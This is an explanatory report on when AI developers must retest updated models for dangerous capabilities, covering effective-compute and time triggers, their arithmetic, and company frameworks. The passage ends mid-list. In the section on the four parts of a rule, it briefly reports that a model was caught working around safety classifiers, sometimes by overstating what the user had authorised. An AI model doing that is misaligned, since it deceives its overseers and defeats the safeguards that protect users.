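# When an Updated AI Model Must Be Retested for Dangerous Capabilities

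## What a retesting rule has to decide

A retesting rule is a provision in a law or company policy that determines when a developer must test an AI model again for dangerous capabilities. Such rules are needed because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek keep changing a model after its first round of tests, by training it further, connecting it to new tools, adjusting its safeguards and opening it to more users. Any such change since the last full assessment is an update. Many updates leave a model's abilities roughly unchanged, but some add abilities that the earlier tests never measured.

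The rules come from three places. Developers write safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do about the results. The EU AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, who can use the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. US state laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

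### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It might consist of expert-level questions, software for the model to break into, or a trial in which people attempt a hard task with the model's help. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised stronger protections. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

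A full assessment combines a complete set of these evaluations with a risk analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Because of this judgement, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

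### Pre-training, post-training and compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and instructions for calculating with them. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the large first run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and each error shifts the weights slightly. Most of a model's general abilities come from this stage.

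Post-training is all the later training of the same model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) names three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and strengthens whatever led to success.

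Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Effective compute adjusts this count for better algorithms, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms counts as doubling the compute.

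### Several versions from one pre-training run

A developer can post-train the same pre-trained model more than once and release each result. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its V4 line, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026. On 31 July it released V4-Flash-0731, the finished version of the line's smaller model. According to the company's change log, quoted in Dale (2026), *DeepSeek V4正式版来了，新能力浮出水面，性价比之王开战*, the model has the same structure and size as its preview, and DeepSeek redid only the post-training. It scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The preview of V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many parameters, had scored 67.9 on version 2.0 three months earlier. The different test versions make the comparison rough, but it suggests how much post-training alone can change a model's performance.

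DeepSeek (2026) lists the finished V4-Pro on 13 August, an experimental vision version of Flash on 21 August, V4.1-Flash on 10 September and another V4.1-Flash on 17 October. Version numbers are a poor guide to what has changed in a model, because a developer can give a new number to a model that has only had more post-training, or keep the old number for one with different weights.

The second round of training can also happen at a different company from the first. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by taking Kimi K3, another developer's model, and continuing its reinforcement learning, which was already extensive. Scores on four coding tests rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points.

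### What an update can contain

Further training is only one way to change what a model can do or who can use those capabilities. Some updates change the model's weights, and others do not.

| Change | What the developer does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | Trains a model from scratch | Yes, entirely |
| More reinforcement learning or fine-tuning | Continues training an existing model | Yes |
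| Distillation | Trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs | The smaller model gets new weights; the larger one keeps its own |
| New tools | Connects the model to a web browser, for example | No, unless the developer also trains the model to use them |
| More computing at the time of use | Lets the model reason for longer, or produce several answers and choose one | No |
| Altered safeguards | Changes filters, instructions or the model's trained refusals | Only if the developer retrains the model |
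| Wider access | Opens the model to more people | No |

An update that doesn't change the weights can still matter a great deal. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on a hard coding test at its lowest effort setting and 30.9% at its highest. The weights were the same at both settings, but the model used more computing on each problem at the higher one.

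Access also changes the risk. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model at first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Opening such a model to everyone would give many more people those capabilities without changing any capability score.

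### Model, version and system

Whether a rule covers all these changes depends partly on whether it refers to models or systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and finds the boundary between the two terms badly blurred. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, the specification needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts.

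On this account, the instructions that a company places before every conversation and any database from which the model retrieves documents belong to the system. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of trained weights attached to a frozen model, belongs to the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use on its own. Safety filters are harder to classify. A filter that follows hand-written rules is a system component, but a trained filter has parameters of its own, and Sun and colleagues count it as part of a model only in some cases.

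A version is one release with its own name or date. Versions do not always match models one to one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model inside two systems. They have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Mythos more permissive safeguards and restricts it to vetted users. V4-Flash-0731 and its preview have the same name, size and structure but different weights.

The definitions do not specify how much the weights must change before a model counts as a new one, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They criticise an earlier proposal by Hacker and Holweg to separate substantial from insubstantial modifications, because it only moves the ambiguity to the word "substantial". That criticism is fair, but somebody still has to set a threshold. A rule that applies to any change of weights would cover a fix to a model's spelling but miss an effort setting that nearly triples a test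 score without changing the weights.

### Why developers do not test every update in full

Repeating the full assessment after every update would take a lot of expert time, because the most informative tests use people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of a later Anthropic system card, quotes the results of two expert exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Each had 16 participants and a 16-hour task. If everyone worked the full time, the two exercises took 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 hours, or 64 eight-hour working days, not counting the work of writing the tasks, recruiting the experts and grading their reports. The exercises were one part of the testing of one version, which Anthropic released ten weeks after the previous version.

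A rule that requires too little retesting, however, can miss large gains in capability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable on a small budget, without doing anything that looks like building a new one. If nobody tests the result, it is released with safeguards designed for a weaker model.

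Suppose, for illustration, that a full assessment costs $5 million, including the cost of delay, and that an undetected crossing of a dangerous threshold would cause $10 billion of harm on average. Testing is then worth the cost if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing such a miss. That chance is surely lower after a typo fix in the system's instructions, but it may well be higher after three months of new reinforcement learning. Because the developer pays for the assessment while other people would bear most of the harm, there is good reason not to leave the choice to the developer alone.

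The calculation also assumes that the assessment works. Mowshowitz doubts that it does, at least when progress is slow. In his view, each new model is modestly better than the last, the company judges each time that no threshold has been crossed, and the method may not show in advance when one will be. If an assessment catches only half of the crossings, it is worth half as much, and the break-even chance that an update has crossed the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000 in the example.

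### The four parts of a rule

Any retesting rule, whether it comes from a company or a legislature, needs a baseline, a quantity to measure, a threshold and a consequence. The first three together form the trigger.

The baseline is the earlier model against which the developer compares the update, and the choice can change whether the update counts as an advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, with gains in several areas, but as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model then in general use, which the company had already assessed.

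The choice of baseline also matters when a model is updated repeatedly. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment once a model's training compute reaches twice the baseline, and a model had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP at its last full assessment. Three updates then each raise the total by 30%, to 2.6, 3.4 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the baseline is the last fully assessed model, the third update triggers the rule, because the total is now 2.2 times the starting figure. If the baseline is the previous version, the ratio is 1.3 each time, and updates of this size never trigger the rule. The definition of a model also affects the baseline. EU guidance, for example, treats a provider's later training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

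A retesting rule might be based on compute, elapsed time, a test score, or a judgement about risk. Compute is easy to count but doesn't capture an update that changes only the tools. Scores are closer to what people worry about, but whether a change counts as significant can depend on the test. With a threshold of five points, SWE-2 would be a significant change from Kimi K3 on two of the four coding tests that Cognition reports, where it gained 5.8 points, but not on the other two, where it gained 4.5. None of these tests is a dangerous capability evaluation, but a rule based on such evaluations would have the same problem.

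Thresholds can be numbers, like the fourfold and sixfold rises in effective compute that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used, or words like "substantial" and "material". With a number, a developer knows in advance whether a change will require retesting, but it can also stop just short of the threshold. Words can cover a change that nobody foresaw, but the developer interprets them first, and it has the most to gain from a narrow interpretation.

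The consequence specifies which tests the developer must run, and before what event. The developer may have to repeat the full assessment, run a few automated checks, or only revise a document. When one company modifies another's model, as Cognition did, the consequence must also specify which company does the work. The frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares typically place evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The timing matters because a rule that applies only at public release leaves a developer free to use an untested model on its own computers, which also carries risk. While Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5.1, the company's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

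## Effective compute and fine-tuning time as triggers

The earliest company frameworks set numerical triggers for retesting. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promised to retest a model once its effective compute had risen by a fixed multiple. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time limit, to cover improvements made after pre-training. All three companies have since replaced those versions, but the old triggers are precise enough that readers can work out which updates they would have covered.

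### The 2x, 4x and 6x triggers

Anthropic's trigger came first, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and also "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". The compute trigger covers bigger or better training runs, while the three-month trigger covers changes a company makes to a model after pre-training, which may add very little to a compute count.

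The 4x interval only works with a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design warning tests that a model would trip at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If the dangerous level is 60 units of effective compute, the warning tests trip at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units shows no warning, but it trips the warning at the next test, at four times that (39.6 units), while still a third short of the dangerous level. Training can continue while the tests run. With a 3x buffer, the warning tests would trip at 20 units, so a model could show no warning at 19.9 and not be tested again until 79.6, well past the dangerous level. Anthropic added that more dangerous models might need a test at every 2x increase.

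OpenAI used a 2x threshold from the start. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, committed the company to testing "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework set no fixed time limit and did not define effective compute or a major breakthrough. A shorter summary by the company, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, put the tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The summary alone would not cover an update to a finished model, but the framework would, because it applies before, during and after training.

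In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". It wanted early warning tests that would flag a model before it came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. This buffer is no bigger than the interval between tests. If the dangerous level is at 60 units of effective compute and the warning is at 10, a model tested at 9.9 units would show no warning, and its next test would come at 59.4. Unless the warning tests flagged models earlier than the framework required, Google might not learn of the problem until the model had almost reached the dangerous level.

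Anthropic rewrote its own rule in version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, and kept the new wording through version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025. From then on a quick preliminary assessment decided whether a model needed the full one. Anthropic would run the full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had been through one, which meant meeting at least one of two conditions:

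- The model does notably better on automated tests of potentially dangerous abilities. Anthropic set the bar at a fourfold rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as better prompts, have accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at their discretion. Below the standard, "no further testing is necessary".

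The time limit had doubled, from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the shorter cycle pushed teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. This is a reasonable complaint, since a good evaluation takes a lot of expert time, but the longer interval also gives a model twice as long to improve between tests. By July 2026 Anthropic had moved to a different design, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on documents called Risk Reports.

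### Calculating effective compute

The arithmetic is a multiplication:

effective compute ratio = physical compute ratio × algorithmic efficiency ratio

If a baseline model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a new one used 4 × 10^25, physical compute has doubled. If better data, architecture and training methods also make each operation worth 2.5 of the old ones, the new model's effective compute is 2 × 2.5 = 5 times the baseline's.

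| Framework | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Does a 5x rise trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | Yes |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | Yes |
| Google 1.0, 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | 4x, on automated tests | 6 months | Yes |

With a 2.5x efficiency gain, a developer reaches the 6x trigger after raising physical compute 2.4 times, and the 4x trigger after raising it 1.6 times. It reaches OpenAI's 2x trigger at 0.8 times, so a model trained on 20% less physical compute than its predecessor would already be at the threshold. The reason to use effective compute is that a plain FLOP count would show only the decrease.

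The efficiency ratio, 2.5 in this example, is the hard part to measure. A developer trains a series of small models of different sizes with the old training recipe and plots how their error falls as compute rises. It then trains a model with the new recipe, measures its error, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match it. If the old recipe would have needed 10 × 10^25 FLOP and the new model used 4 × 10^25, the efficiency ratio is 2.5. Dividing 10 × 10^25 by the baseline's 2 × 10^25 gives the 5x increase in effective compute directly. Google's definition also relies on such scaling curves. Google roughly estimated that a 6x rise in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

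The effective compute figure depends on which error the developer measures. In 2023 Anthropic suggested cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. By version 2.0 of its policy, it planned to use a weighted set of tests on subjects such as coding and science. A training recipe that uses much more code might be 2.5 times as efficient at predicting text in general and 4 times as efficient on coding tests. If physical compute also doubles, effective compute rises 5x by the first measure and 8x by the second, and only the 8x reaches Google's threshold. Anthropic called the choice of metric an open research question and left itself free to change it.

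Compute triggers are convenient because a developer can track compute during a training run and pause to test. Suppose the last tested model used 10^25 FLOP, and a new run with twice the efficiency will use 10^26, for 20 times the baseline's effective compute. A 4x trigger requires a test when the run has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the way through, and another at 8 × 10^25, when effective compute reaches 16 times the baseline. The finished pre-trained model has only 1.25 times the effective compute of the last tested checkpoint, so the trigger doesn't require another test, even though this model is the closest to what the company will release.

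The three-month trigger was presumably meant to catch such cases, but a reader of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* pointed out that the policy did not make clear whether the three months also ran during training or only afterwards. Tests on a half-trained model may also understate its abilities, because it has not yet been fine-tuned. Anthropic promised to fine-tune models partway through training before testing them, and relied on the 6x buffer to cover the remaining error.

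At the pace Anthropic estimated for the field from about 2018 to May 2024, the 4x rule would have required a full assessment roughly twice a year, and the 6x rule three in about two years. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that compute for the leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year and algorithmic efficiency by 2.8. Post-training improvements added a factor of 3, which it called an informal guess, for a combined 35 times a year. Without post-training improvements, the figure is 4.2 × 2.8 = 11.8 times a year. At that rate, a developer would reach 2x in 3.4 months, 4x in 6.7 months and 6x in 8.7 months.

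### Who can check the efficiency factor

Outsiders can often estimate physical compute fairly well from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. But to check the efficiency factor, they would need the old and new training recipes, the error curve from the series of small models, and the test set. Together these would reveal how the company has improved its training, which is what it least wants competitors to know.

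Even evaluators with privileged access cannot publish much information of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. The assessment does not show that the redacted evidence included efficiency figures, but the reason Anthropic gave would apply to them at least as well.

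The efficiency estimate matters most near the threshold. Suppose everyone agrees that physical compute has doubled. An efficiency estimate of 1.9 gives an effective ratio of 3.8, and an estimate of 2.1 gives 4.2. Under Anthropic's rule, only the second requires a full assessment. A company could arrive at the lower number without dishonesty, because the choice of test set alone could move the estimate that far. The people choosing the test set also know that a higher estimate would mean paying for a full assessment.

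### Compute-equivalent gain

Post-training raises the same measurement problem. If a developer teaches a finished model to use a web browser, the FLOP count hardly changes, but the model can do more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposes measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

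On a test where scores rise steadily with compute, the conversion is short. If each doubling of training compute adds s points, and the enhancement adds Δ points, then:

compute-equivalent gain = 2^(Δ/s)

Suppose that each doubling of training compute adds 4 points on a coding test, and web access adds 8. The gain from web access is 2^(8/4) = 4, meaning it raises the score as much as using four times the training compute. On a second test, where each doubling adds only 2 points, the same 8-point rise would be a gain of 2^(8/2) = 16. The same enhancement can therefore have different gains on different tests, and for the same rise in score, the gain is larger where extra compute helps less.

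Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements available at the time into five types: using tools, better prompting, scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The team ran no experiments and estimated these figures from other people's published results, relying on extrapolated curves. The estimates are also three years old. Still, a single enhancement worth 5x would exceed a 4x threshold, provided that the rule counts it.

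Whether the rule counts gains from fine-tuning depends on the definition of effective compute, which Anthropic changed. In 2023 it was roughly the compute a model would have taken without any improvements to "pretraining or fine-tuning techniques", so gains from fine-tuning were included. From October 2024 Anthropic referred to an improvement "from a pretrained model" and planned to track effective compute during pre-training. Gains made after pre-training fell under the six-month trigger, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because, it wrote, "we do not yet have a metric" for them. It described the search for a metric as ongoing research and linked to the study by Davidson and colleagues.

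The time limit was a stand-in for a compute-equivalent gain that Anthropic did not trust itself to calculate. Anthropic informally guessed that post-training improves models at 3x a year, which comes to √3, or about 1.7x, over six months. That is far below the 4x allowed for pre-training, which post-training would reach in six months only at a rate of 16x a year. On Anthropic's own numbers, six months therefore looks cautious. It looks less cautious if one technique can deliver 5x in a few weeks, because the limit stays at six months however much new training takes place.

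### What reinforcement learning has added since

Most of the enhancements of 2023 were added to a finished model and took little compute. Since then, reinforcement learning has become a large stage of training in its own right. OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that it trains this series "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Those two models were the first that OpenAI released under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which replaced the beta version that contained the 2x trigger.

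The clearest evidence comes from a model that changed only in its post-training. DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731 overtook the preview of V4-Pro, a model more than five times its size, on a roughly comparable test. If compute grows in proportion to parameters and both models were pre-trained on similar amounts of text, Flash used less than a fifth of Pro's pre-training compute, so a FLOP count with Pro as the baseline would put it far below any trigger.

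The same release also shows how the length of the interval affects when a retest is due. The finished Flash came out on 31 July 2026, a little over three months after its 24 April preview. A three-month limit would have required a new test a week before the release, while a six-month limit would not have required one until late October.

The contribution of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate across the industry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with driving gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, lead author of the 2023 study, attributes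 part of the recent acceleration in AI progress to reinforcement learning making progress easier, as distinct from companies putting in more effort. He calls these views tentative.

However, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that, as of August, progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. He saw no very large jumps despite a great expansion of reinforcement learning, which he had thought might produce very fast progress. A trigger designed for sudden leaps would have had little to detect that year. Steadier acceleration is still a problem for a fixed time limit, because models improve more in the same six months.

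### Testing the time trigger against measured progress

METR's time horizon puts a number on that acceleration. METR gives models a large set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every D months, then over an interval of T months it grows by:

growth = 2^(T/D)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) tested 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of about seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Between those two papers, ryan_greenblatt put it at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

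| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 185 days (2024) | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 135 days (2025) | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.8x | 3.2x |

A six-month limit between tests now allows a 3.2-fold rise, up from 1.8-fold on the old trend. To keep the rise between tests at 1.8-fold, a company would have to retest about every three months, the interval Anthropic gave up in October 2024.

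Anthropic's own policy supplies a concrete case. Version 2.2 named an early checkpoint for autonomy, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Take a model with a time horizon of two hours at its last full assessment. Six months later, at the seven-month doubling time, its successors would be at about 3.6 hours. At 3.6 months they would be at 6.3 hours, most of the way through the range, without the time trigger having required a single new test. (A 50% success rate is a looser standard than reliably doing a wide range of tasks, so the correspondence is only approximate.)

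METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, used a new set of tasks and still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, because years of slower growth lengthen the average. A forum post written after that update, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reached in November. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but the November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

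ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to include more of the uncertainty about human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month figure is off by 10%, six-month growth is between about 2.9x and 3.6x. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty matters a lot for whether a model has reached a given level, but much less for a time trigger, which depends only on the growth rate.

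The more serious objection to the 3.2x figure is that METR's trend counts every kind of progress, including new pre-training runs that a 4x compute trigger would have caught separately. The time trigger only had to cover fine-tuning, tools and prompting. So 3.2x overstates how much progress can go untested under the time trigger alone, by an amount that depends on how much of the recent speed-up comes from post-training. The six-month interval is far too long if post-training accounts for most of the speed-up, but fine if it still adds something like Anthropic's 3x a year. The evidence on reinforcement learning suggests that post-training accounts for most of the speed-up in software, where results are easy to check. We can infer little from it about biology, where a model's practical help to an attacker is slow and expensive to measure.

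### The triggers in practice

Anthropic's use of these triggers is the best documented of any company's. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* describes its testing under version 1.0 of the policy. Anthropic tested a frontier model before release if it had reached at least four times the compute of the last model tested, tested during training if a run passed that threshold, and retested its most capable model every three months.

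Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the company's first review of its own compliance found a small number of shortfalls. In one, Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days late. It used the extra days to improve the evaluations and judged that the risk was minimal. The review also found that standard techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, might have slightly improved the model's performance on some evaluations.

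Three days hardly matter for safety, since a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 2% in that time. The under-elicited tests seem the more important finding, because a test that understates a model's ability affects every decision based on it, even if the company runs it on time. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policies needed more flexibility. The same update lengthened the interval to six months.

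Anthropic applied the later version of the rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to the Claude Opus 4 model it had released and fully assessed in May. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 met neither condition of the "notably more capable" test relative to Opus 4, so the policy required no new evaluations. Anthropic still ran automated tests, which it called voluntary, but left out the resource-intensive parts of a full assessment: trials measuring how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, attempts by experts to make it misbehave, and testing by outside government partners. It kept Opus 4.1 under the same safeguards as Opus 4.

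| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long-form virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a language model | 2.99x | 2.84x |

These scores fit Anthropic's description of an incremental release. The software result stayed under the company's threshold of half the problems, or 21, and several scores fell slightly.

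The test results do not show that the model was below 4x, however, because the addendum gives no effective compute figure. Converting 1.8 extra software problems into a compute ratio requires knowing how many problems each doubling of training compute adds. The addendum does not report this, though Anthropic may well have known it. Calling the automated tests voluntary also seems odd, since the policy defined the first condition by performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. Without any such tests, the company would have had to judge whether that condition was met from what it already knew about the training.

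Anyone can check the time condition from public release dates. Opus 4 came out in May and Opus 4.1 in August, so six months had not passed. Under the three-month limit of 2023, counted from the release of Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to retest its most capable model in August.

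## What developer frameworks require now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer promise to retest a model after a fixed rise in effective compute. Each company now judges whether an update is important enough to need new tests, and its framework describes the threshold in words such as "significantly". Anthropic has kept a time limit, but it now sets how often the company must publish a report on all its public models.

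### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model it covers, the report must set out the evaluation results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the overall risk. The report describes the situation on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication, and covers two groups of models:

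- every model that is publicly available on the coverage date;
- any model in internal use that, in Anthropic's judgement, could pose risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counts.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on unreleased models, and its misalignment analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls only "Model 2".

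Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of all of those already analysed models. It then has 30 days to publish. The policy does not define "significantly".

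Version 3.4 requires less than version 2.2, which required a full assessment of a "notably more capable" model. Anthropic must now publish an analysis, for example of how the new model changes its earlier conclusions. It also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, "for example, via capability evaluations", but it chooses which evaluations to run.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. They need approval from the board and the Trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

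Anthropic can release a model months before a Risk Report covers it. Suppose it publishes a report on 1 March with a coverage date of 30 January, and releases a new model on 31 January. The March report need not cover the new model, and the next report may come as late as 1 September, seven months after the release. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured in November 2026, the best models' time horizons would grow nearly fourfold in those seven months (2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8). Anthropic would have to publish something sooner only if it judged the new model significantly more capable.

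### How Anthropic's baseline has moved

Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic made that judgement by comparing a new public model with the models in its most recent Risk Report. Version 3.4 widens the comparison to every model whose relevant risks the company has analysed in any public document, including system cards. Adding models to the baseline can raise but never lower the level a new model must exceed, so the trigger now applies no more often than before, and possibly less often.

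Suppose Anthropic counted a 10-point rise on some capability scale as significant, and the best model in its last Risk Report scored 50. The next two releases score 57 and 64, each with a system card that analyses its risks. Under version 3.0, the second release is 14 points above the baseline and needs a new analysis. Under version 3.4, the baseline has already risen to 57, so the gain is 7 points and the trigger does not apply.

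The change is easier to defend than the arithmetic suggests, because each model that raises the baseline has its own public analysis. The next Risk Report must also cover every model still on the market. But version 3.4 sets no minimum standard for the earlier analyses, so a short passage in a system card may raise the baseline as much as a thorough study would.

Anthropic also narrowed its rule for internal models. Version 3.0 covered internal models that posed significant extra risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 counts only risks from misalignment and automated research. An internal model that became much better at designing pathogens would therefore not need an analysis for that reason until its release. Anthropic may reason that its own staff are unlikely to build such weapons, though someone who stole the model's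 weights might.

### What happened to the 4x and six-month triggers

Version 3.0 dropped both. The policy's changelog gives no reason and describes the version only as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's accompanying post presents the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

The policy's introduction does explain another change at length. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses, the least careful ones could set the pace. That is a reason to make safeguards depend on what competitors do, but it doesn't affect how often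 a company should test its own models.

A note Anthropic published two weeks before the rewrite comes closer to an explanation. The company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but found that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly hard and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5, so it was already using a trigger defined in words alongside the numerical ones.

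### OpenAI's covered deployments

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the resulting risks. A Safeguards Report documents the protections around a model, while a Capabilities Report documents the test results. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

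- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- an agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- a significant change in the conditions under which an existing model operates, such as opening it to fine-tuning or releasing its weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
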